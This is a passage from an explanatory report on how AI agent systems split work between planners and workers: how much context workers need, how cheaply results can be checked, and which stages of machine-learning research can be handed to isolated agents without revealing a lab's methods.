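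This check does not guarantee that the smaller claims are true or that anyone can prove them. The planner's steps also have to suit the abilities of its workers. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) tested this on tasks in which a model has to write a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. A planner trained for its particular worker solved 42.3 per cent of a set of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 33.0 per cent for one trained without regard to the worker. Its intermediate steps were less like those in the reference solutions, but they suited the worker better. The advantage disappeared on tasks where the order of the steps was fixed, presumably because there were few ways to vary the plan.

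Workers can do some of the planning. In one of Chung and colleagues' examples, a worker saw only one lemma from the blueprint, which stated that a certain kind of polynomial cannot have only one or two non-zero coefficients. The worker ran out of time before proving it, but explained how to divide the problem into cases and suggested a new lemma for each. The planner adopted the suggestion almost word for word, and workers proved every new lemma in the next round.

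Systems that write proofs in ordinary language may not split up the proving at all. *QED* (2026) describes a system for attempting open math problems. One agent plans the intermediate claims, much like a blueprint, but a single agent then writes the entire proof, and others check it. Without Lean, a mistake in one agent's lemma could easily pass unnoticed into the other agents' work.

### What a lemma gives away

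The polynomial example also shows that two lemmas from the same proof can reveal very different amounts about the overall problem. The problem asks how few non-zero coefficients a polynomial of degree five can have if its roots are five different whole numbers. The worker's original lemma was that two non-zero coefficients are not enough. Anyone who reads it can guess the question and much of the answer. One of the smaller lemmas was that X⁵ + a has at most one whole-number root. Many proofs could use this lemma, so a worker who sees only this would have little idea what it was for.

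Lemmas near the end of a proof tend to reveal more, because they have to connect directly to the theorem. Even a routine lemma may come with a list of earlier results that shows the worker how the planner intends to prove the theorem.

Chung and colleagues instruct their planner to write lemma statements that can stand alone, with every variable and assumption spelled out, so a worker sees every special condition the lemma relies on. They also tell it to choose names that describe the content, such as "k_expansion", instead of "lemma_1". Descriptive names help in an ordinary project, but numbered names would better hide a lemma's purpose.

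New definitions are harder to hide. A worker can't prove anything about a concept without knowing its definition or at least some of its properties. Before Claude Shannon published the idea of information entropy, he could have asked someone to prove a routine inequality about logarithms for one of his proofs and revealed almost nothing. But to get help with a lemma about entropy itself, he would probably have had to share the definition, which was the discovery.

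### Exact interfaces and cheap checks

MAKER's puzzle and Lean proofs have two properties in common. The first is a small, exact interface through which a planner and a worker exchange tasks and results. A Hanoi worker receives three lists of numbers and returns three lists and a move. A Lean worker receives a formal statement and returns a proof of exactly that statement. The results don't depend on tone, emphasis or unstated assumptions, so their meaning stays the same even after a hundred hand-offs.

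Ordinary prose is less reliable. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) examined records of research agents that searched the web. When a search returned a single result, the agent mentioned it in its next message only 57.1 per cent of the time. Some of the omitted results were probably not worth mentioning, so the omission rate overstates how much useful information was lost. The paper also estimates, from other records, that about one in sixteen instructions from one agent to another led to work that missed the point. If such failures were independent, all 20 instructions in a series would succeed only 28 per cent of the time.

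The second property is that answers are easy to check. MAKER checked them mostly by voting, which works because each step has one correct move and software can detect whether two answers are identical. Voting would be much less useful for proofs, since two workers may find different proofs that are both correct. Lean can accept either without comparing the two. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) applies a similar rule to proofs about software, counting a new lemma as established only once Lean has accepted both it and every new lemma it depends on.

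A check is especially useful if it still takes little work as the task grows. To see whether a Hanoi move is legal, a program only has to compare the disk with the top disk on the destination peg, however tall the stack is. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) contrasts this with River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying people across a river under rules about who may be left together. Checking a single move there takes more work as the group gets larger.

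An exact format alone does not protect divided work from errors. In the tax experiment, every worker returned its decision as a structured record, and software checked that the record was complete and cited a rule consistent with the decision. When Santos inserted one false record in the correct format, accuracy fell in every arrangement, and it fell most in those that split the work most finely. The later workers received a plausible record and had little else to compare it with.

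Lean checks the reasoning in a proof but not whether the formal statement means what its author intended, so a worker can correctly prove the wrong theorem. In a test by Chen and colleagues on 143 problems in theoretical computer science, nearly all of Turing Agent's translations into Lean were valid code, but only about 57 to 62 per cent expressed the original claim correctly. To catch such errors, someone has to compare the formal statement with the original text and understand the definitions and assumptions behind it. Turing Agent makes this comparison for the main theorem before proving begins, but checks intermediate claims only when an agent is unsure of their meaning, because reviewing all of them would take too many resources.

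## How much context helpers need in agent systems

MAKER's workers could make a million moves because each worker's short prompt contained everything it needed. An agent that fixes a bug or researches a company has no such prompt. It learns what matters as it opens files, runs commands that fail and reads useless web pages, and after an hour its context may hold 100,000 tokens of this history. If this main agent (the planner) then hands part of the work to a helper (a worker), it has to decide how much of the history to pass on.

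### A fresh context and one message back

A program called a harness, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, runs the agent. It sends the model its context, carries out the model's tool calls, and adds the results to the context before the next call. The planner starts a worker by making a tool call that describes the task. The harness opens a new context with this description and perhaps some standing instructions, but without the planner's history. The worker then makes its own tool calls, possibly dozens, and the harness passes only the worker's last message back to the planner. The worker's other steps don't enter the planner's context, so the planner may later send another worker to repeat a search that found nothing.

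In *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), each worker's prompt contained the task, any input from the planner, and instructions for that kind of job. It also told the worker to put its result, or the exact path of any file it had made, in its final message.

A worker in an agent system is usually only partly isolated, because it has tools. It may be able to search the web or open the project's files, so it can often find information missing from its prompt. A worker in one of Ought's question trees, by contrast, could only ask subquestions. In agent experiments, "no context" usually means the worker receives no history, but it may still have access to plenty of material.

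Workers can sometimes start their own workers, which creates a risk that each one passes on its entire task and nobody does it. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes a coding agent that prevents this. A worker that wants to delegate must state which part it will hand over and which part it will keep, and the harness refuses the request if the worker keeps nothing.

### An instruction, the full history or a selection

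*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared different amounts of context. Its planner can only start workers and give the final answer. For each worker, it chooses an instruction, context, tools and a model. The experiment used 50 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps of searching, reading files and reasoning, and varied only the context. Workers received no context beyond their instruction, everything in the planner's context, or curated context, for which the planner selected and condensed the relevant parts of the history.

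The table shows the average that the paper reports and the number of tasks each version solved, calculated from the percentages for each difficulty level.

| Context given to workers | Level 1 (19 tasks) | Level 2 (27 tasks) | Level 3 (4 tasks) | Reported average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Instruction only | 17 | 22 | 3 | 86% |
| Full context | 18 | 21 | 3 | 84% |
| Curated context | 19 | 24 | 3 | 96% |

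Two of the reported averages don't match the results by level, which add up to 42, 42 and 46 tasks, or 84, 84 and 92 per cent. On these figures, curated context was ahead by four tasks. Even if it solved every task that another version solved, so that the two differed on only four, chance alone would favour it on all four one time in 16, so the experiment is too small to settle the question by itself.

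Ruan and colleagues explain the two lower scores differently. Workers given only an instruction lacked important results and small clues from earlier steps, while irrelevant material in the full history often distracted workers who received it. The second explanation is plausible because the full history contains everything the planner could have selected from it. If workers really do worse with the full history, the extra material must be the cause.

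The workers given only an instruction might have done better if the planner had put all the necessary data into it, as Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues required. In the GAIA test, the researchers removed the separate context but did not ask for fuller instructions to replace it.

Curated context also depends on a capable planner. On the 165 tasks in GAIA's validation set, a system with Gemini 3 Flash as the worker solved 80 per cent when Gemini 3 Flash was also the planner, but 57 per cent when the planner was the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Training the small model on 2,000 examples of good planning raised this to 68 per cent. The planner splits the task as well as selecting the context, so these differences don't show how much selection matters by itself. A simple single agent using Gemini 3 Flash solved 49 per cent of the tasks. The best version of the system cost $0.79 per task, about 11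 times as much as that agent.

### Irrelevant text makes models check less

Models can do worse with a long history even when it contains no relevant fact for them to overlook. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave models olympiad maths problems either alone or after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays. With the extract, the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, fell from 73.8 to 64.0 per cent, and it wrote about half as much reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell less, from 82.8 to 80.3 per cent. Models also usually reasoned for less time when they had already answered an unrelated problem in the same conversation, or had to solve two problems at once.

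The extract did not seem to confuse the models. Any mention of Shakespeare in their reasoning was a brief note that the text was irrelevant. In a closer look at one model, Qwen3-32B, the reasoning with the extract was only 12 per cent shorter up to the first possible answer, but 36 per cent shorter after it, where the model would normally double-check.

To confirm that the surrounding text was responsible, the researchers took nearly complete reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. It finished within 64 tokens 21 per cent of the time when it saw only the problem, and 46 per cent of the time when 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare came first. They also told models to recheck everything. Starting from the same reasoning, Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 68.3 per cent with Shakespeare still in context and 71.8 per cent without it.

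Less checking doesn't always lower accuracy. In the most extreme case, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 74 per cent less reasoning on a set of science questions, but its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. In a closer test of two models on maths, accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard problems, which suggests that a clean context would help difficult research subtasks more than routine ones. But an agent's history is usually more relevant to its task than the Shakespeare text used in the experiments, and Rodionov and colleagues left tests on agents to future work.

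### How much earlier work a subtask depends on

Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, measured how much of an agent's history is relevant to its next step. They used records of agents working on benchmark tasks, mainly fixing software and searching documents. A language model labelled which earlier turns' results each turn depended on. The researchers built a graph from these dependencies and defined a subtask as a path that doesn't branch. For example, the turns in which an agent opens a file, edits it and tests the change might form one subtask, while a turn in between, in which it examines an unrelated error message, belongs to another.

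They then calculated what each session would have cost if every subtask had included only the earlier turns it depended on.

| Session's context | Average calls at each depth of the graph | Depth of the graph | Input tokens saved | Cost saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shortest (under 25,000 tokens) | 1.3 | 7 | 8% | 2% |
| Longest (over 100,000 tokens) | 2.7 | 23 | 33% | 30% |

Longer sessions contained more work that could proceed separately, but their chains of dependent steps were also about three times as long. Even in the longest sessions, removing every unrelated subtask left two-thirds of the input.

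That doesn't mean each step needed two-thirds of the history, because the input also includes a harness's standing instructions and tool descriptions, which come to more than 11,000 tokens in Claude Code and Codex. The calculation also kept or removed whole turns, so a step that needed one line of a file was counted as needing the whole file. On a finer measure, agents later referred to specific values, such as names or numbers, from only 27 per cent of the text their tools returned. But this is probably too low, because an agent that reads a settings file, sees nothing wrong and looks elsewhere has used the file without mentioning its contents.

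No agent repeated the tasks with the smaller contexts, so the savings in the table are accurate only if the labels were right and agents would have worked equally well with less context. The researchers tested a rougher method on live runs. After several stretches of work, the harness replaced the history with a short summary that listed the agent's searches and commands but left out most of their results. GPT-6 Luna, a small model, then re-read 25 per cent less text from its history but made 9 per cent more tool calls, because it had to look up some of the missing information again.

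The worker could recover the missing information because it still had access to the files. If a laboratory withholds the same information to protect a recipe, it has to block access to the files too, and the worker can then only ask the planner, guess or give up.

### Removing noise and removing information

Shortening a context often helps when it removes irrelevant material, as in the Shakespeare experiment, but hurts when it removes something the worker needs, as it did for the worker who read "her hand" and assumed a proposal of marriage. In the retirement dinner example, whoever orders dessert will do better without ten pages about the seating plan, but needs the note about nut allergies. So if agents improve with a fresh context, the reason may only be that their old one contained a lot of irrelevant material.

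A laboratory that wants to hide its recipe can start by removing irrelevant material from what it gives workers. This reveals less and may also improve the work. For example, a worker fixing a data loader doesn't need notes from a failed experiment on a different model. But once the irrelevant material is gone, each further cut is likely to remove something useful, such as the data that would explain why a training run keeps failing.

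Curated context can make a leak worse, because a good one-page briefing lists the choices that mattered, which someone who obtained 100,000 tokens of raw logs would have to work out.

### The cost of repeating information

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested when separate contexts are worth using. They studied skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of job. An agent can load a skill's instructions into its own context or start a worker that reads them in a fresh one. The researchers compared the two methods on 64 long tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark for agents with skills.

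With the benchmark's human-written skills, agents that loaded the instructions themselves did at least as well as agents that used workers. With new skills that specified what a worker needed and what it should return, agents that used workers did better, and the smaller models gained most. One of these new skills turns a security scanner's report into a table. From its description, a planner knows to send the report's location, the severity level to include and the columns to use, and to expect a list of records with eight named fields.

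Language models wrote the new skills from records of successful runs on the same tasks, so the inputs each step needed were already known. The mathematicians who wrote a Lean blueprint from a finished proof had a similar advantage. But a planner starting an unfamiliar project has to guess which inputs its workers will need.

Using workers also took substantially more tokens in total, even though it shrank the largest context on over 80 per cent of tasks for the stronger models. Workers can't see the planner's context, so the planner has to repeat the relevant parts to each of them. Park and colleagues found savings from separate contexts partly because their calculation left out the tokens needed to write these briefings.

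Briefings can quickly use up the savings from splitting a session among workers. Suppose a session has 60 steps that each add 1,000 tokens. A single agent that re-reads its whole history at every step re-reads 1.77 million tokens, while six workers who do ten steps each re-read only 270,000 in total. But at the prices Park and colleagues list for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a new input token costs 25 times as much as re-reading an old one, and an output token costs 100 times as much. If the planner writes a separate briefing for each worker, splitting the session is cheaper only when each briefing is shorter than about 1,900 tokens, or roughly 1,400 words. If the planner can copy existing text without rewriting it, the limit is about 7,400 tokens. Both limits would be lower if we included the planner's other calls and the workers' reports.

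A budget of 1,400 words is plenty for a primality test but may be tight for a worker who has to understand why five earlier experiments failed.

### Where splitting work helps and where it hurts

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of team. An expanded version covers 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total budget of steps as the single agent, so each member could take fewer steps.

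The table shows two of the four kinds of team. Isolated workers had no contact with each other, and the system combined their outputs without comparing them. In the other kind, a planner divided the work and checked the results. The last two columns show the percentage change from the single agent's score.

| Task | Single agent's score | Isolated workers | Planner and workers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
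| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8 | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9 | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | −15% | −3% |
| Terminal commands | 34.4 | +2% | −19% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | −70% | −50% |

Averaged over all tasks and all four kinds of team, the change was −0.3 per cent. On web research and office tasks, teams whose members discussed the work directly beat the single agent by 9 and 6 per cent respectively, and did better than either arrangement in the table.

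Financial analysis is easy to divide among workers. One can read news about regulation, another can read a company's filings, and a third can look at its operations. None of them needs the others' findings before the planner combines them. A single agent that tried to cover all three ran its searches one after another and didn't get far with any of them.

In Minecraft, by contrast, a single agent made a wall in three turns. It looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The team gave the recipe to one worker, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two workers were unnecessary, because looking up the recipe was instant and everyone could already see the inventory. Part of the 50 per cent loss therefore came from spending a fixed budget on unnecessary coordination, so the loss doesn't measure how much missing context hurts.

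Kim and colleagues rated the financial and Minecraft tasks as almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the tasks differed in how much each step depended on the one before. They found that extra agents usually stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The strongest models in the study were from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. More capable models will pass that threshold on more tasks, so they may gain less from teams on work of this difficulty. The results for software and terminal commands are less certain because each combination attempted only 20 tasks.

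Larger teams have to use more tokens to coordinate. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that on app-building tasks, average token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. In larger teams, both the average and the total rose.

### Anthropic and Cognition

In June 2025 two AI companies gave seemingly opposite advice. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described Claude's research feature, in which a lead agent plans the research and starts several workers that search in parallel, each in its own context. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as workers beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent in Anthropic's internal tests.

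The team also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Kim and colleagues found that, with equal budgets, a planner and workers did no better than a single agent on web research, so much of Anthropic's gain may come from doing more searching. Separate contexts still make the extra searching easier, since a single agent that read everything the workers had read would soon fill its own context.

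Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, an essay in which co-founder Walden Yan argues that multi-agent systems lose context. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) compares the problem to a game of telephone, in which important information disappears as agents pass it on. Yan's example is a clone of the mobile game Flappy Bird, with different workers making different parts. One might draw a pixelated background while another draws a smoothly shaded bird, so the parts don't match even though each is good on its own.

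Giving both workers the full task doesn't solve this, as Floyd points out in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*. The original request doesn't mention a drawing style, because nobody chose one until a worker started drawing. The second worker would need to know what the first has decided, but if they work at the same time, the first hasn't decided yet when the planner writes the briefings. A planner can avoid some of these clashes by fixing the style in advance, but to avoid them all it would have to anticipate every such choice.

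Cognition preferred a single agent with an unbroken history. For tasks too long for one context, it trained a smaller model to condense the history into its key events and decisions. *Cognition / Devin*, a guide to the company's approach, describes this condensing as hard to get right. The agent also works from curated context here, but that context is a summary of its own work instead of a briefing from a planner.

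Ten months after the essay, Cognition said circumstances had changed and Devin now used several agents for a few specific purposes. Its revised rule, as eChai Ventures summarises it in *Should I build one agent or a team of agents working together?* (2026), is that extra agents can do research or review as long as only one agent writes. Anthropic's workers fit this rule because they search and report back, while the lead agent decides what to do with their findings.

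Reading is easier to divide among workers than writing, because workers who only read can't make conflicting changes. Reviewers don't need the whole history if they can judge the finished code by running it. But the agent that writes the code has to know every decision that affects it, so in a research project that agent would probably end up knowing most of the recipe.

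## Which parts of a research project can be handed over

Cognition's rule that only one agent should write came from building software. Machine-learning research involves a lot of software, but researchers also have to choose a question, decide what evidence would answer it and interpret surprising results. In most of the experiments so far, workers solved puzzles, answered questions about documents or searched the web, and somebody had already decided what counted as a good answer.

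There is much less public evidence about research itself, partly because laboratories keep the details secret. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers.

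### One agent with the whole project

The clearest public test gave an agent as much of the project as possible. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, a budget for experiments on graphics chips, its own computer and access to the open web. It could not see the original paper or its findings. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

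The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. But the authors, who reviewed both papers, clearly rejected them, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared. The reviewers knew an agent had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers is also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the test with newer models.

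The agents were given whole projects, with only the authors' own work withheld, so a narrow view of the task can't explain why they failed. The authors did have an advantage, since they had thought about their questions for months. But a laboratory that splits up a similar project should expect trouble at the stages where the agents did badly even with the whole project in front of them.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

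OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish the tasks that the company's researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents working without human intervention completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents either failed the remaining tasks or needed help with them.

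The type of work affected agents' success more than its length did. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25 per cent of the time at writing code to run finished models for users.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise since March may not be due only to greater ability. Suppose monitoring and serving code were the only two kinds of task, and agents got no better at either. If monitoring went from a fifth of the tasks to two-fifths, overall success would still rise from 36 to 47 per cent.

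These figures measure whether agents finished their tasks, without accounting for how much information they had. An agent that completes a three-hour task may have started with one sentence or a detailed plan, and may have had access to the whole code base. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier report from September, describes agents troubleshooting the company's internal research systems, so at least some agents could see much of its code. A success rate of 46 per cent is therefore no evidence that an isolated worker could do nearly half of these tasks.

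The September report also found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. Some interventions probably supplied a fact the agent lacked, and only those show that it needed more context. Others may have corrected a bad decision or reflected a researcher's change of mind.

Poor research judgement may help explain why agents fail. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The two rejected papers suggest that more context may not fix poor judgement.

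### Choosing the question

A worker can suggest research questions from little more than a topic. To choose between them, it has to know the laboratory's goals and past attempts, what other teams are doing and how much computing power is available.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. While exploring a field, the scientists often asked the model to propose things to investigate. Once they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied the question or idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. This shows what scientists chose to delegate, which may be less than the model could have done.

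At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, and very little of the text that agents write is high-level planning. Planning matters more than that small share suggests, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines. Such decisions apparently remain with people who know the whole programme.

Agents' contribution to ideas may be growing. The researchers interviewed at OpenAI credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage. Whether those insights required a view of the whole project would depend on what information Codex had at the time.

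### Designing the experiment

The person who designs an experiment has to know how the result will be used. Suppose a laboratory has a new filter for its training data and wants to know whether the filter makes models better at mathematics. A worker who is asked to compare two sets of data using a small model can do so. But if the laboratory plans to use the filter to train a model a hundred times larger, it mainly needs to know whether the benefit grows or disappears with size, and a worker who doesn't know about the larger model has no reason to test several sizes.

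An agent can understand the purpose of a project and still test its hypotheses poorly. Kirgis and colleagues' agents understood their research questions and proposed directions that closely resembled the authors' own. But the agents then rejected their hypotheses after testing them on small datasets they had picked by hand or generated themselves. The reviewers called the choices of data and experiments unprincipled.

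A planner can design the experiment alone and give workers only the finished specification, such as which models to train, on what data and with how many repetitions. But workers who come across a flaw in the design may not recognise it, because they haven't been told what the experiment has to rule out.

### Writing the code

Code is easier to hand over when its job is described precisely. A worker can write a function that scores a model's answers if it knows the format of the answers, the scoring rule and what the function should return. If the code has to fit into a larger system, the worker also needs to know the conventions the rest of the system relies on. Code for serving a model may have to suit the model's design, the chips it runs on and the number of people using it. That could be one reason agents at OpenAI succeeded at this work only a quarter of the time, though the work may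 also be harder.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) appears at first to show that research code splits into very small pieces. It tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers by writing the code from scratch and reproducing the results. Each attempt is graded against a tree of requirements, which divides the paper's core contributions into smaller and smaller parts until each part can be marked pass or fail. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these final parts, or about 416 per paper.

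There are three kinds, and each has its own evidence.

| Kind of part | What has to be true | Evidence for the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The code appears to implement a requirement correctly | Documentation, source code and the script that runs everything |
| Execution | A particular experiment has run | The same, plus the log of the run |
| Result | The output matches a finding in the paper | Documentation, the script, the log and the output files |

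Some parts of a research project can be graded separately but not done separately. In one of the PaperBench trees, a part passes if removing a certain term from a forecasting method lowers the method's average score for every model, dataset and training arrangement. A grader can check this from the recorded scores, but to produce those scores, a worker needs both versions of the method, all the datasets and models, and code that runs every combination.

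The parts also share decisions. If one worker tests the method with the term and another tests it without, they have to prepare the data in the same way. Otherwise, each may pass its own checks even though the difference between their scores doesn't show the term's effect. One piece of code can also satisfy many parts at once, which is probably why one paper's tree has 2,551 entries and another's has 94.

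Even to grade a single part, the AI grader received the whole paper, the whole tree and the ten files that seemed most relevant. The researchers made each part small enough for an expert who already knew the paper to check in under 15 minutes.

The agents received the full paper and clarifications from its authors, but not the tree, so they had to work out for themselves what to replicate. People had spent several weeks building each tree after the research was finished, with help from one of the paper's authors. The tree therefore shows how to divide a problem that somebody has already solved, like a Lean blueprint drawn from a complete proof.

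The best agent in the original tests, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 per cent. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4 per cent after 48 hours (best of three attempts), compared with 26.6 per cent for OpenAI's o1. These models are long out of date, but o1's results on a version of the benchmark that graded only the code are still useful. It scored 43.4 per cent there, and those scores were only weakly correlated with its scores on the full version. Code that looks right may fail when it runs or produce the wrong result, so a planner can't tell that a piece is finished just by reading the worker's code.

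### Running and monitoring

To start a training run, a worker needs the command, the settings and access to the machines. To monitor the run, the worker needs its measurements as they arrive, a description of what is normal and instructions for handling problems. For example, a planner could say that the loss, a measure of the model's errors, should fall steadily, and that the worker should raise an alarm if it rises for more than 200 steps. The worker would not need to know what was in the training data or why anyone was training the model.

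This makes monitoring the most promising stage to hand to an isolated worker, and OpenAI's 79 per cent is consistent with that. But the agents at OpenAI may have had far more information about their runs than the worker in this example. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often problems occurred. If nine runs in ten are healthy, a worker who never raises an alarm is right 90 per cent of the time but catches no problems.

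Some problems are visible only to someone who knows the purpose of the run. For example, a run should be stopped if its loss is falling unusually fast because test questions have leaked into the training data, but someone who doesn't know what the run is for could mistake the fast drop for progress. A planner can add a rule for this case in advance if it has thought of the possibility.

Restrictions can also change which experiments get run. In August, OpenAI moved work on Astra into more secure research environments after finding evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent, and an increase for other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. OpenAI saw this as a sign that researchers had partly switched to other models. Restricting where a model can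 run is different from restricting what an agent can see, but if a laboratory isolates agents only on its most sensitive project, its researchers may likewise prefer to work on something else.

### Debugging

When a program crashes with an error message, a worker can often fix it with the message, the relevant code and the documentation. Agents seem to be good at this. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments reported falling attendance in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Fewer people also asked for help in one of the company's main support channels. But agents inside the company could look up whatever they needed, so these declines are weak evidence of how they would do with only the error message.

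Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a similar example. It estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share, weighted by human working time and based partly on Claude's own ratings, rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. In one case Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair. Even if the prompt is very short, an agent that can trace a fault through a pipeline has access to much more information than the prompt contains.

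An earlier METR study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), suggests how much longer work takes without such knowledge. METR collected five issues (requests to fix or change something) from its own software and compared how long the software's maintainers and skilled outside contractors spent on them. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

Both groups could program, so most of the extra time probably went into learning how the software worked, where the fault might be and which solution the maintainers would accept. Five issues from one organisation can't give a reliable average, and the maintainers may have been better suited to the work in other ways. An agent reads faster than a person, so lacking the same knowledge may slow it down less.

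Unlike an isolated worker, the contractors could learn what they didn't know by reading the code. If a training run fails because another team changed the order of the data, an outsider with access to everything may need a day to find the cause, while the person who made the change would guess it at once. A worker who can't see the data pipeline may never find it.

The comparison also affects how to read claims about the length of tasks AI can do. METR's time horizons give the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long it takes someone with the right skills but no knowledge of the particular project. At the ratios above, a task that takes such a person two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. OpenAI's figures also use estimates of human time, and if those assume a researcher who already knows the project, a task in the two-to-four-hour group might take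 an outsider 10 to 72 hours.

### Interpreting the result and choosing the next step

A worker can calculate an average or draw a graph with only the data and an instruction. To interpret the result, the worker also has to know how the experiment worked, what else could have produced the same numbers and what earlier experiments found. If a model scores three points higher after a change, the difference may be an important improvement or well within the usual variation between runs, and only someone who has seen the other runs can tell which.

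Kirgis and colleagues' agents had run all their own experiments, but they still presented weak negative results as substantive findings. The experiments were too small to support those findings, and the reviewers said the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

Criticism was easier to hand over. The researchers told the agents to send their drafts to a helper agent and to outside AI review tools. Over dozens of rounds of revision, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections the human reviewers made later. A reviewer who reads only the finished paper can therefore find real flaws without knowing how the project developed. But since every draft was poor, the reviews don't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

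The main agents made little use of the criticism, usually adding caveats to their existing findings and continuing in the same direction. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours of a six-day project and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They also left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent, although they could check their spending at any time and had been told to use what was left.

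Choosing the next step therefore needs more context than any other stage, and these agents did it badly even with all of that context. The decision depends on the goal, the results so far, the failed attempts, the remaining money and time, and an idea of what a good enough answer would look like. A worker could compare two proposed experiments from a short summary, but whoever writes the summary makes part of the decision by choosing which failures to include.

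Mistakes at this stage also spread to later work. On 6 October OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

### Teams of research agents

In October, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and more than two-thirds of researchers regularly had at least four running at the same time. The September report's count includes helpers started by other agents. These figures measure activity and would be the same whether the agents shared everything they found or worked in isolation.

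In the projects by Kirgis and colleagues, the division of work was simple. The main agent kept the question and results, and reviewers saw a draft and sent back criticism. They also list several other projects in which agents improve AI systems, with different ways of passing on what earlier attempts found:

| Project | What the agents do | What decides which work continues |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher (2026) | Agents work in parallel on training a stronger model with supervision from a weaker one | The stronger model's performance |
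| Darwin Gödel Machine (2026) | Coding agents modify their own code and form a branching archive | Scores on coding benchmarks |
| AIDE2 (2026) | Agents improve the tools and instructions of an automated experiment loop | Scores on separate benchmarks |
| Agent Laboratory (2025) | Several agents handle reading, experiments and writing in turn | People can comment between stages |

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that starts from an archived version inherits the improvements in its code, even if nobody tells it why they worked. The system can use a score to keep a better version without anyone understanding it. In Agent Laboratory, the experiments build on the reading and the report builds on the experiments, so findings have to pass from one stage to the next. Kirgis and colleagues compare the projects in their list by task and how someone judges it, not by what each agent saw, so the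 list can't show how much a team gains from sharing.

Sharing results can save agents many experiments when they search for improvements in parallel. Suppose there are 100 promising changes to a training method, and ten agents each test 20 of them at random without seeing each other's results. They will run 200 experiments but test only about 89 different changes on average, so more than half of the experiments will be repeats. With a shared list of results, they could test all 100 changes in 100 experiments.

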